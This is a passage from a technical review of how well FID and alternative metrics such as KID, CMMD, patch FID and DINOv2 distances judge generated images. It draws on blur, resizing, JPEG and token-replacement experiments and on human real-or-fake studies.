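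These tests are easy to pass, though. The mildest noise in the 2017 experiment already made up a quarter of the image. Each test also compares different amounts of one kind of damage, which doesn't show whether FID ranks a swirl and a blur as a person would. And the undamaged faces start with an FID close to zero, which is the lowest possible score, so almost any change in the features will raise it. A real generator's images already have errors, and a new defect can cancel one of them instead of raising the score.

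### One part of the face at a time

Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, tested much more specific changes. They computed the Fréchet distance with six networks:

- Inception-V3.
- CLIP, in the small ViT-B/32 version.
- SwAV, trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels.
- SwAV-FFHQ, trained the same way on the FFHQ portraits.
- FairFace, trained to classify the race, age and gender of faces.
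- Identity, trained to recognise whether two photographs show the same person.

One experiment changed a single attribute, such as a hat, skin tone or hair length. It used StyleGAN2 to generate 1,427 plain faces and image-editing models to make a second version of each face with the attribute added. From 1,000 of these pairs, it assembled two sets of faces in which the attribute's frequency differed by 0% to 100%, and measured the distance between the sets, using ten random draws for each percentage.

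Hats had the largest effect of any attribute in Inception-V3 and SwAV. Both networks responded very little to wrinkled or smooth skin, chubby faces and frowns. SwAV was trained without ImageNet's class labels, so the emphasis on hats can't come from the labels alone, and the photographs probably contribute. FairFace and SwAV-FFHQ put more weight on skin tone. FairFace also responded strongly to hair length, perhaps because hair length helps predict gender.

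The pairs are imperfect because adding glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, and adding wrinkles made people squint. Kabra and Balakrishnan kept eight of the original twelve attributes in the shorter version they presented at a 2024 workshop, and the findings stayed the same.

The other experiment is closer to the artefacts that a generator produces. They took real FFHQ portraits at 512×512 pixels, used a segmentation network to locate nine regions such as the eyes, nose and hair, and blurred one region at a time. The blur filter was 111 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 100, so each blurred pixel is close to a plain average over a square more than a fifth as wide as the image. This much blur practically erases an eye. To compare networks, they divided each distance by the distance that the same network gave for completely blurred portraits.

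| Network | Response to blurred regions |
|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Almost none for the eyes |
| SwAV | Almost none for the eyes; insensitive to the nose and mouth |
| SwAV-FFHQ | Misses the eyes, nose, mouth and lips; weak for hair |
| FairFace | Misses the eyes, nose, mouth and lips; stronger for hair |
| Identity | Detects all of these facial features, the nose most of all; weak for hair |
| CLIP | Clear for every region, whatever its size |

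Kabra and Balakrishnan conclude that damage to the eyes, nose or mouth does not affect distances in ImageNet-based feature spaces. For Inception-V3, their results support this only for the eyes. This is still serious, because viewers look at the eyes early and would notice at once if they were missing.

Resizing can't explain why Inception-V3 missed the blurred eyes, since a whole eye is large enough for the blur to remain visible after the image is reduced to 299 pixels. The remaining explanations are the learned features and the averaging over position, which the experiment doesn't separate. Training on faces evidently isn't enough, because two of the three face networks also missed the eyes. The training task seems to matter more. The Identity network has to tell people apart, and eyes and noses help with that. But the networks also differ in design and in the number of features, from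 512 to 2,048, which may account for some of the differences in their results.

The choice of network also affects which generator scores best. Kabra and Balakrishnan compared StyleGAN2 with LDM (a latent diffusion model), EG3D (a GAN that models faces in three dimensions) and NVAE (a variational autoencoder). The table gives their Fréchet distances from the FFHQ photographs. The scales differ between networks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

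| Network | StyleGAN2 | LDM | EG3D | NVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (FID) | 3.1 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 35.9 |
| CLIP | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| SwAV | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| FairFace | 1.6 | 10.9 | 34.2 | 56.9 |
| SwAV-FFHQ | 0.4 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Identity | 17.8 | 6.9 | 162.0 | 44.1 |

StyleGAN2 ranks first under five of the six networks, and the diffusion model ranks first under Identity. The diffusion model's advantage there more likely comes from a wider variety of people than from better eyes, because its precision in the Identity features was 37.8%, against 59.4% for StyleGAN2.

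### Local defects in other tests

Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models*, found damaged eyes by accident while adjusting a StyleGAN2 control that makes faces look older or younger. They generated 10,000 faces at each setting, and beyond a certain range the control distorted the eyes. FID did not reveal the distortion, but the error of a face-matching network rose sharply. A measure of how much the generated faces resemble each other was also anomalous, because the faces all had the same distortion. The control also changed the faces' apparent race, gender and emotion, and the effect of these changes on FID could have masked an effect of the eyes.

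Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Metrics that Matter*, using brain scans in which the tumour outlines were already known. They blurred only the pixels near the edge of each tumour, at several strengths, and separately varied the brightness inside the tumour in rings around its centre. Nearly all the scores they tried, including FID and KID, were insensitive to these local changes, although FID and KID did change when noise was added to the whole image. The scans came from BraTS, the same collection in which *M3-Score* found that FID ranked noise and blur perfectly. FID therefore detects widespread damage to these images well and local damage badly. A blurred tumour edge matters to a surgeon, but an untrained viewer might not notice it, so this is weaker evidence about defects that people see at once.

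### How resizing changes the score

FID can also fail by changing a lot when people see little or no difference. Resizing is one cause because, as Parmar and colleagues found, the usual FID programs introduce aliasing when they resize images.

Shrinking a row of alternating white (1) and black (0) pixels to a third of its length shows how aliasing arises. From a distance the original row looks grey, so the small version should be grey too. A bilinear filter that widens with the reduction combines five neighbouring pixels with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The new pixels then alternate between 5/9 and 4/9, which is nearly even grey. A filter of fixed width gives all its weight to the central pixel at this reduction, so it keeps only every third pixel and the result is again pure white and pure black. Relative to the row, the stripes are now three times as wide as before, a pattern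 that the original did not contain. On a portrait, the same fault makes hair and the rims of glasses look noisy.

To measure the effect, Parmar and colleagues shrank 1024-pixel FFHQ photographs to 299 pixels with a good method, bicubic interpolation with an adaptive filter, and then shrank the same photographs with other methods. The score between the two sets would ideally be close to zero, since they show the same pictures. They also scored StyleGAN2 faces, first using a different method only for the generated images and then for both the generated and real images.

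| Resizing method | Real faces against themselves | StyleGAN2, generated images only | StyleGAN2, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic, adaptive filter | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Bilinear, adaptive filter | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| Bilinear, TensorFlow | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Bilinear, PyTorch | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No filter (nearest pixel) | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Real photographs resized by the PyTorch method had a worse FID (4.36) than StyleGAN2's faces resized properly (2.98). The mismatch in the third column can easily happen when one team publishes statistics for the real images and another resizes its generated images with different software.

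Resizing the real and generated images with the same method removes most, but not all, of the problem. The methods that cause aliasing gave StyleGAN2 slightly better scores, and the crudest gave the best. Parmar and colleagues interpret this to mean that good resizing preserves more of the differences between real and generated faces. In tests with several models trained on 2,000 faces, and with successive snapshots of one model that turns horses into zebras, the resizing method could also change which model or snapshot scored best.

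Researchers often shrink the training photographs as well. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ to 256 pixels with different methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The average FID was 6.21 with the adaptive bicubic filter and 4.82 with no filter, although the training set made without a filter had visible flaws for the generator to copy. The lower score therefore means a closer match to worse pictures. Parmar and colleagues suspect that images which have lost information are easier to imitate.

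### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding what people are least likely to notice. It stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, and rounds off the fine variations within each block. A quality setting from 0 to 100 controls how much it rounds.

Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel FFHQ faces as JPEGs at quality 75, the default in a common Python library, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The two versions looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21. StyleGAN2 scored around 3 on this dataset, so an invisible change to real photographs raised FID several times more than replacing them with generated faces did. Recent methods at the time typically differed by less than 1. Rounding to whole pixel values changed FID by less than 0.01, so it did not cause the difference.

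Compression can also improve FID. The photographs in LSUN Church, a collection of church exteriors, were JPEGs of quality 75. StyleGAN2 trained on them had an FID of 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved its images without compression, and 3.48 when they saved the same images as JPEGs of quality 87. The generator had evidently learned to reproduce part of the compression pattern, and saving its images as JPEGs added some of the rest. On FFHQ, whose photographs were uncompressed, compressing the generated images made FID worse.

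The choice of real images explains why the two datasets gave opposite results, since FID improves as images get closer to the reference set, including in file format. The size of the effect, however, comes from the network. A change that people can't see moves the pool3 features further than StyleGAN2's errors do, whereas blurring away the eyes barely moves them. Inception-V3 reacts strongly to fine patterns that cover the whole image, so it doesn't simply ignore fine detail. This is consistent with the averaging over position, which dilutes local changes but not widespread ones.

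KID followed the same pattern as FID in the resizing tests, with scores of 0.0043 for the PyTorch method and 0.0075 with no filter. Since KID does not fit a Gaussian, FID's Gaussian fit is not the cause. Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that resizes every image with the adaptive bicubic filter, and they advise researchers to store training images without lossy compression.

### Detail that never reaches the network

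Proper resizing prevents false patterns but can't keep fine detail. Inception-V3 receives images at 299×299 pixels, so each pixel it receives covers about 47 pixels of a 2048×2048 original, or about 188 of a 4096×4096 one. The resized images might be almost identical whether a generator drew every eyelash correctly or smeared them all together.

In the JPEG tests, compression raised FID less for 512-pixel faces than for 256-pixel ones. The FID program shrinks the 512-pixel faces, which removes some of the compression damage, but it enlarges the 256-pixel faces, which leaves the damage in place.

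Generators now routinely produce images of 2048 to 4096 pixels. *AReA* (2026), which presents a method for making such images more efficiently, uses FID to measure how far its outputs drift from those of the unmodified model, but warns that the score reflects layout and colour rather than fine detail.

### Scoring pieces of the image

The usual remedy is to cut patches out of the full-size images and compute FID on the patches. *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020), an early example, divides each image into 256×256-pixel squares, then shifts the grid by 128 pixels in both directions and cuts again. A 768×512-pixel photograph yields six squares from the first grid and two from the second. A standard test set of 24 such photographs provides only 192 squares, which the researchers considered too few for FID.

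*Preserve to Compress* (2026) uses nearly the same method on larger collections, but still cautions that there are few square patches for 2,048 features and that overlapping patches share content. *PixelRush* (2026) points out that a patch score can also be lower than the ordinary score just because it uses more samples.

No single method of computing patch scores has become standard, and scores from different methods are not comparable. *ScaleDiff* (2025) and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) both report patch scores beside ordinary FID and KID. *UltraDiff* (2026) takes four random patches from each image. *RectifiedHR* (2025) takes ten, each 1024 pixels wide, and shrinks them to 299, which still merges about twelve pixels into one.

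Lehman Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026), in *WaiT for the Signal*, show how much the ranking of generators can depend on resizing. They cut five 299×299-pixel pieces from the corners and centre of each 512-pixel ImageNet image and passed them to Inception-V3 without resizing. They also computed a distance without a neural network, using wavelets, which split an image into a coarse version and the differences between neighbouring areas at several scales. They discarded the coarse part and averaged the Fréchet distances of the 255 remaining parts. Lower is better in every column.

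| Generator | FID | Five-crop FID | Wavelet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| WaiT-H/16 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 0.67 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.70 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| JiT-G/32 | 1.78 | 5.56 | 1.16 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.44 | 1.75 |

JiT-G/32, a large diffusion model that builds images from blocks of 32×32 pixels, has a much lower (better) FID than the older DiT-XL/2. But when FID is computed on full-resolution crops, JiT-G/32's score is more than twice that of DiT-XL/2. In enlarged samples from the related JiT-H/16, the seeds of a strawberry and the eye and beak of a bird are blurred. This weakness barely affects ordinary FID but shows up in FID computed on the crops.

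Five-crop FID still misses some visible defects. RAE has the lowest FID and five-crop FID of all the generators compared, yet its enlarged samples contain a visible checkerboard pattern. The crops were not shrunk, so resizing can't have hidden the pattern. The features or the formula are more likely causes. The wavelet distance does penalise RAE, but it gives the blurry JiT-H/16 a slightly better score than the sharper WaiT-H/16.

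Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues designed WaiT and chose which samples to enlarge, so the pictures are examples and don't show how common the defects are. They report that their scores agree well with human preferences on PIPAL, a benchmark for image restoration rather than generation.

The reference set is also a problem here. Only 5.3% of ImageNet's photographs are at least 512 pixels along their shorter side, so most of the real images in the 512-pixel comparison are enlargements, and a generator gets credit for matching the traces that enlarging leaves. For larger images, the researchers switched to OpenImages, where they could select photographs that were large enough. There, a change to WaiT at 1024 pixels made FID slightly worse, from 9.74 to 10.11, but improved five-crop FID from 21.71 to 16.03.

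Patches also lose information that ordinary FID retains. A 299-pixel crop covers about a third of a 512-pixel image but only 0.5% of a 4096-pixel one. A crop from the larger image may contain only skin or grass, and a face with three well-drawn eyes could go undetected because no crop includes all three.

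## Replacing random pieces of an image lowers FID

In the 2017 tests, more noise or blur always raised FID, as it should for a measure of image quality. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues damaged images differently, by altering the compressed code from which some generators build an image and then turning it back into pixels. The resulting images look plainly broken, yet their FID is lower, and therefore better, than that of the undamaged ones.

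### Image tokens

Some image generators compose images from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements, much as language models compose text from a fixed vocabulary. A network called VQGAN learns this visual vocabulary, known as a codebook. Its encoder converts an image into a grid of codebook entries, called tokens, and its decoder converts such a grid back into an image. *Muse* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2023) describes a Google text-to-image generator whose codebook has 8,192 entries. A 256×256-pixel image becomes a 16×16 grid of tokens, so each token corresponds to a 16×16-pixel square, although it also affects surrounding pixels.

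Muse starts with an empty 16×16 grid of tokens and fills it in 24 steps. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the most probable predictions and discards the rest. A second model then translates this grid into a 64×64 grid, for a 512-pixel image, in 8 more steps.

### The token-replacement experiment

Jayasumana and colleagues encoded a set of Muse-generated images into VQGAN tokens. They replaced each token, with probability $p$, by a random one from the codebook, then decoded the result. At $p = 0.2$, this would change about 51 of the 256 tokens in a 16×16 grid. The replacements are scattered over the whole image and are unrelated to their surroundings, so a patch of sky may take on the texture of an animal.

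Jayasumana and colleagues measured FID against 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The undamaged images had an FID of 21.40. At $p = 0.2$ it fell to 18.02, an apparent improvement. CMMD, their proposed replacement for FID, worsened from 0.721 to 1.190 and rose with every increase in $p$. Images from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, gave the same results.

No one rated the damaged images, so Jayasumana and colleagues rely on examples, in which the damage is easy to see. Jia and colleagues provide some independent support. In 2026, they used similar token replacement to train a quality score. They gave each damaged training image a target quality of $\exp(-20p)$, choosing the constant 20 because it made the trained score agree best with human ratings. At $p = 0.2$, the target is 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, their encoder describes a whole image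 with only 128 tokens, so replacing a fifth of them may do more harm than it does in VQGAN.

### Finished and unfinished Muse images

Random tokens are an artificial defect. To test a more natural one, Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full Muse model with a version stopped after 20 of the 24 steps for the coarse grid and 3 of the 8 for the fine one. Both versions used the same random seeds, so the paired images had the same content and differed mainly in quality.

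Three people chose the better-looking image in each pair or said they were indifferent. A version won a comparison if at least two people chose its image. The test covered all 1,633 PartiPrompts, a set of prompts for evaluating text-to-image models. Lower scores in the table are meant to be better.

| Version | Comparisons won | FID | FID∞ | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muse | 92.5% | 21.40 | 20.16 | 0.0105 | 0.721 |
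| Early-stopped Muse | 6.9% | 18.42 | 17.19 | 0.0080 | 0.951 |

FID∞ estimates FID for an unlimited number of images, so sample size does not explain the error. The raters agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement.

The raters judged images made from PartiPrompts, which include abstract and fanciful requests, but the scores were computed on images made from COCO captions. In principle, stopping early could do less harm to ordinary scenes like those in COCO. The margin of 92.5% to 6.9% makes a complete reversal unlikely, but having raters judge images made from COCO captions would have settled the matter.

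The version of Muse that Jayasumana and colleagues used, which was trained on the WebLI dataset, also started from an unusually high FID of 21.40. Chang and colleagues had reported 7.88 on COCO for their own 3-billion-parameter model, which was trained on different data. A generator with an FID as high as 21.40 differs from COCO in many respects, so a new defect has more chances to cancel an existing error. *aMUSEd* (2024), which describes an open reproduction, points out that Muse is closed source, so outsiders can't easily check how much this matters.

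### Scores during refinement

FID has the same problem with images from a generator's intermediate steps. Jayasumana and colleagues computed FID and CMMD after each of Muse's last eight steps. The images became visibly sharper and CMMD fell each time, but every unfinished set had a lower FID than the finished one. A developer who relied on FID would have concluded that the later steps made the images worse.

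This result is not fully independent of the token-replacement experiment. An unfinished Muse image contains many tokens that the model would have discarded and predicted again, so both tests use images with tokens that fit badly with their neighbours.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a better check because it refines an image by removing noise. In a 100-step run, both FID and CMMD improved during the early, very noisy stages. They disagreed only at the end, when CMMD kept falling through the last five steps but FID rose in the last two. Images differ only subtly this late in the process, and there were no human ratings to confirm that the last two steps improved them. The Muse results are therefore stronger evidence against FID than the Stable Diffusion ones.

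### How CMMD is calculated

CMMD stands for CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy. It begins by passing every image through the image encoder of CLIP, in the large version ViT-L/14@336px, which produces an embedding of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. For real embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and generated embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CMMD} = 1000\left[\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}\right]$$

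The three terms are the same averages as in KID, with a different measure of similarity. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. The factor of 1,000 only makes the numbers easier to read.

The similarity $k$ is a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls as they move apart. Nothing here requires the embeddings to follow a Gaussian distribution, despite the kernel's name. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, prefer this kernel to KID's cubic one because it is sensitive to differences of every order. With unlimited data, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

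CMMD needs fewer images than FID. FID has to estimate about 2.1 million distinct covariances, and errors in these estimates raise the score when there are few images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect is for real photographs. Random subsets of ImageNet, compared with the full training set, had an FID of 4.13 with 10,000 photographs and 0.85 with 50,000. CMMD only averages similarities over pairs, and its formula is unbiased, so small samples make it noisier but do not raise or lower it on average. KID is also unbiased.

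Jayasumana and colleagues tested FID and CMMD on Stable Diffusion images and found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to become reliable, while CMMD was consistent even with small sets. The kernel distance used in CMMD is also faster to compute, taking 0.07 seconds for 30,000 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, compared with about 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance used in FID.

### The effect of the wide kernel

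The other reason why CMMD needs few images lies in the value of $\sigma$. Two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, which is very little beside a $\sigma$ of 10, so $k$ always lies between 0.98 and 1. Since $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, the kernel can be expanded as

$$k(x,y) = e^{-1/100}\left(1 + \frac{x\cdot y}{100} + \frac{(x\cdot y)^2}{20{,}000} + \cdots\right)$$

The term in $x\cdot y$ compares the means of the two sets. The term in $(x\cdot y)^2$, which also depends on the covariances, has a weight 200 times smaller. The expansion in the supplement omits $\sigma$, which gives the two terms equal weight. With $\sigma$ included, CMMD is close to ten times the squared distance between the average CLIP embeddings of the real and generated images. Each average is a vector of 768 numbers, which is much easier to estimate than a large covariance matrix.

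*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) proves that, in general, a Gaussian kernel distance approaches $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ grows, where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the means of the two distributions. The paper does not test CMMD itself.

The expansion shows that, for embeddings of length 1, everything beyond the means can add at most about 0.1 to CMMD. Token replacement raised CMMD by much more than that, from 0.721 to 1.190, so the random tokens must have moved the average CLIP embedding away from COCO's. At this setting, the Gaussian kernel also mostly loses its theoretical advantage, which is its sensitivity to differences of every order. Two sets with the same average CLIP embedding would get a CMMD close to zero even if one were much more varied. Jayasumana and colleagues report that changing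 $\sigma$ had little effect on the overall trends in their experiments.

### Why FID fell

The random tokens changed the pool3 features enough to lower FID by more than three points, whereas the features barely changed when Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred the eyes in portraits. FID improved because the change brought the features closer to those of the COCO photographs. A network more sensitive to the damage would not necessarily have helped, because a larger change in the same direction could have lowered FID even further.

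FID may have ranked the two versions of Muse wrongly because it fits Gaussians to Inception features, which Jayasumana and colleagues show are far from Gaussian for COCO photographs. But KID, which does not fit a Gaussian, also ranked them wrongly. This suggests that the problem lies in the features or the reference set, although KID and FID are not completely independent. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used KID's kernel in a statistical test on two sets of 780 Inception embeddings. The test detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs, but a rotation of the embeddings around an unchanged mean in only 3. FID also includes the difference between the means, so both scores could fall for the same reason if stopping Muse early moved its average features towards COCO's.

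CMMD's success alone does not establish the cause because, as *TRIG* (2026) notes, CMMD replaces both the network and the distance. Comparing it with KID helps a little, since both are kernel distances that respond strongly to the means, yet they ranked the two versions of Muse in opposite orders. The most natural explanation is that the average embedding moved towards COCO in Inception-V3 and away from it in CLIP. That would make the network more important than the distance, but this is an inference because no one reported the two means.

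The reference set could matter because generated pictures differ from COCO photographs in ways that are not defects. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on a later generator, attributes the FIDs of Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3 to a deliberate preference for more vivid colours than those in COCO. Damage that makes a vivid picture duller could therefore improve FID.

This explanation does not fully account for one of Jayasumana and colleagues' tests. They applied the token replacement to the COCO photographs themselves and measured FID against the clean originals, so the two sets had the same scenes, captions and original colours. FID still fell over the first few levels of damage. Identical sets already have the lowest possible FID, zero, so the series presumably began with photographs that had passed through the encoder and decoder. This step alone can change FID considerably. *Generating Diverse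 High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019), which describes an earlier token-based generator, reports that encoding and decoding real images gave an FID of about 10 instead of about 2, partly because of slight blurring. Random tokens might restore some of the fine roughness that the encoder had smoothed away, which would bring the features closer to those of real photographs. No one has tested this, but it would explain how visible damage can lower FID even when the content of the two sets matches.

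Vashist and colleagues compared distances more cleanly by keeping the network the same. They encoded 5,000 web images with Stable Diffusion's encoder, added Gaussian noise to the code and decoded it. They compared the results with the originals using DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels or captions. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, while the average distance from each damaged image to its nearest original in the same embedding rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. The damage therefore changed the DINOv2 embeddings, but precision and recall only measure whether images fall inside spheres, and the spheres were large enough to contain the damaged images. The test doesn't explain the token result, because it didn't include FID or CMMD. It does show that using a newer network is not enough if the statistic discards the differences in its embeddings.

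### Later tests of CMMD

CMMD has since become a common score. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls it the modern standard and computes it on only 2,000 images, but treats it as a partial guide because it penalises the extra variety that the paper's method is designed to produce. *Imagen 3* reports CMMD, FID and the Fréchet distance on DINOv2, and finds that improving one of the three tended to worsen the others.

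Comparisons with human rankings of whole generators have been less favourable to CMMD than the Muse test. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, ran three:

- For four generators on PartiPrompts, FID and CMMD both gave the same order as people did.
- For nine generators and a set of real photographs from the HPDv2 preference benchmark, FID ordered 86.7% of the pairs as people did and CMMD 80.0%.
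- For nine newer generators on COCO captions, by their count, FID ordered 41.7% of the pairs correctly and CMMD 30.6%, when guessing would give 50%. CMMD put Stable Diffusion 1.5 first, although people ranked it last.

With the published settings, which are embeddings of length 1 and $\sigma = 10$, CMMD cannot exceed 40. Koo and colleagues report CMMD scores as high as 66, so they can't have used those settings. The human votes also reflected how well an image matched its prompt, which neither score measures.

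Jia and colleagues compared FID and CMMD scores with human preferences for nine generators and a set of real images. The rank correlation was 0.648 for FID and 0.527 for CMMD. On a smaller benchmark of six generators, they report correlations of 0.771 for FID and 0.657 for CMMD, but calculating them from the scores in the same table gives about 0.26 and 0.49, which would put CMMD ahead. Neither benchmark gives a firm reason to prefer FID or confirms that CMMD agrees with people in general.

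*Gram-MMD* (Napolitano and Nguyen, 2026) looked at realism alone. It took 480 generated images that people had rated for realism from 0 to 100, sorted them by rating into 24 groups of 20, and compared each group with 1,000 COCO photographs. CMMD separated the groups reasonably well up to a rating of about 60. Above that, where the images approach photographs, it no longer fell as the ratings rose. Twenty images per group is a small sample even for CMMD, and Napolitano and Nguyen were promoting their own score, but the pattern fits the Muse results. The best current generators make subtler errors than the obvious damage Jayasumana and colleagues tested, and CLIP may not detect them.

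Napolitano and Nguyen also found that the CMMD distance to real street photographs was slightly smaller for computer-rendered street scenes (0.494) than for real photographs of cars (0.517). They regard this as an error, since only the car photographs are real. But the car photographs differ in content from the street photographs, and a distance between distributions should reflect that.

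## Human judgements compared with FID for 41 generators

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared human judgements for 41 published generators with 17 automatic scores, most of them computed with several different networks. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether images were real. A comparison of this size can show how often FID misranks published generators, which tests on a few generators or on deliberately damaged photographs can't.

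Thirteen of the generators produced images like those in CIFAR10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. The other 28 produced images at 256×256 pixels: 11 like those in ImageNet, 9 like the FFHQ portraits and 8 like the pictures in LSUN Bedroom.

### The real-or-fake task

Each experiment tested one generator. Participants saw one image at a time, either a training photograph or a generated picture, and answered "real" or "fake". They judged 40 practice images and then 200 test images. They knew that half of the images were real, and they learned the correct answer after every response. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. At least 25 people judged each generator, and in total 1,036 participants gave about 207,000 test answers.

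The human error rate is the share of the 200 test images that a participant misjudged, averaged over participants. If nobody could tell a generator's images from photographs, participants would be guessing and the rate would be 50%. The rate combines two mistakes, accepting a generated image as real and rejecting a real one as generated, and both become more common as generators improve. With bedrooms from the diffusion model ADM-dropout, people accepted 44.0% of the generated images and rejected 33.4% of the photographs. With a Projected GAN, the shares were 14.0% and 14.4%, although the photographs came from the same pool of 2,000.

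Participants had no time limit but averaged only about one to two seconds per image (199 to 429 seconds for 200 images, depending on the generator). The error rate therefore mostly reflects defects that people notice at a glance. It also reflects what participants learned to look for from the practice images and feedback. Stein and colleagues included this practice deliberately. They criticised the study by Yang and colleagues because its viewers had no practice, had not seen the training photographs and had to judge the vaguer quality of being "photo-realistic".

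### Where FID reverses the order

Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets. On ImageNet and LSUN Bedroom they did so significantly more often than every other type, and the other types did not differ significantly. On CIFAR10 the order, from most to least often, was diffusion models, GANs, variational autoencoders and normalising flows (generators built from reversible steps). On FFHQ there was no significant difference between GANs, diffusion models and transformer-based generators, but only GANs were represented by more than one model. All three types outperformed the single variational autoencoder.

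FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models whose images fooled people far more often. The table shows some of the clearest cases and includes the Fréchet distance computed on DINOv2 embeddings (FD-DINOv2). Distances can be compared only within the same column and dataset.

| Dataset | Generator | Type | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3% |
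| ImageNet | GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 228 | 21.2% |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 112 | 30.9% |
| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 203 | 26.6% |
| LSUN Bedroom | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 548 | 14.8% |
| LSUN Bedroom | ADM-dropout | Diffusion | 2.20 | 60 | 38.7% |
| LSUN Bedroom | DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 230 | 26.7% |
| FFHQ | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 436 | 25.5% |
| FFHQ | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 592 | 12.0% |
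| FFHQ | StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 5.30 | 515 | 21.5% |
| FFHQ | Efficient-VDVAE | Autoencoder | 34.88 | 514 | 8.8% |

StyleGAN-XL has a lower FID than LDM, but people misjudged half as many images when shown its output as when shown LDM's. Diffusion-Projected GAN, which is a GAN rather than a diffusion model, has the best FID for bedrooms but was among the easiest generators to detect.

On FFHQ, InsGen and Projected GAN have the same FID, but the human error rate is more than twice as high for InsGen. The Projected GAN result also supports an earlier finding by Sauer and colleagues, from only 28 viewers, that people rate its faces below StyleGAN2-ADA's despite its better FID. StyleNAT, another GAN, ranks first on this dataset by both measures, with the lowest FID (2.11) and the highest human error rate (29.9%).

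Differences in resizing are too small to explain these reversals. Stein and colleagues found that their choice of resizing filter for the FFHQ photographs raised StyleGAN2-ADA's FID from 4.30 to 5.30, but it ranks the same among the nine generators with either value. Their selection of generators may matter more, because they used the version and settings with the lowest FID for almost every one. When developers have already selected for a low FID, the remaining differences may indicate quality less reliably than they would in an unselected group.

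### Correlations on each dataset

Stein and colleagues show most of their correlations as charts. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) give numbers for the same human data in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* A good distance should have a correlation near −1 with the human error rate, because images from a generator with a larger distance should fool fewer people. For precision and density, the correlation should ideally be +1. Density is a variant of precision that counts how many of the spheres around real embeddings contain each generated embedding.

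| Score | Ideal | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | LSUN Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −1 | −0.96 | +0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| KID | −1 | −0.95 | +0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Precision, Inception-V3 | +1 | +0.86 | +0.17 | +0.16 | −0.27 |
| Density, Inception-V3 | +1 | +0.94 | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| FD-DINOv2 | −1 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Kernel distance, DINOv2 | −1 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
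| Precision, DINOv2 | +1 | −0.71 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −0.08 |
| Density, DINOv2 | +1 | −0.86 | +0.58 | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| Fréchet distance, SimCLRv2 | −1 | −0.37 | +0.52 | −0.54 | +0.19 |
| CMMD | −1 | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

All four Inception scores work well on CIFAR10. Among the eight CIFAR10 generators with an FID below 5, the published figures still give a correlation of about −0.87, so the result is not due only to the very poor generators, which any score would put last. One possible reason is that any defect in a picture 32 pixels wide affects a large part of the image, so averaging over position doesn't dilute it much.

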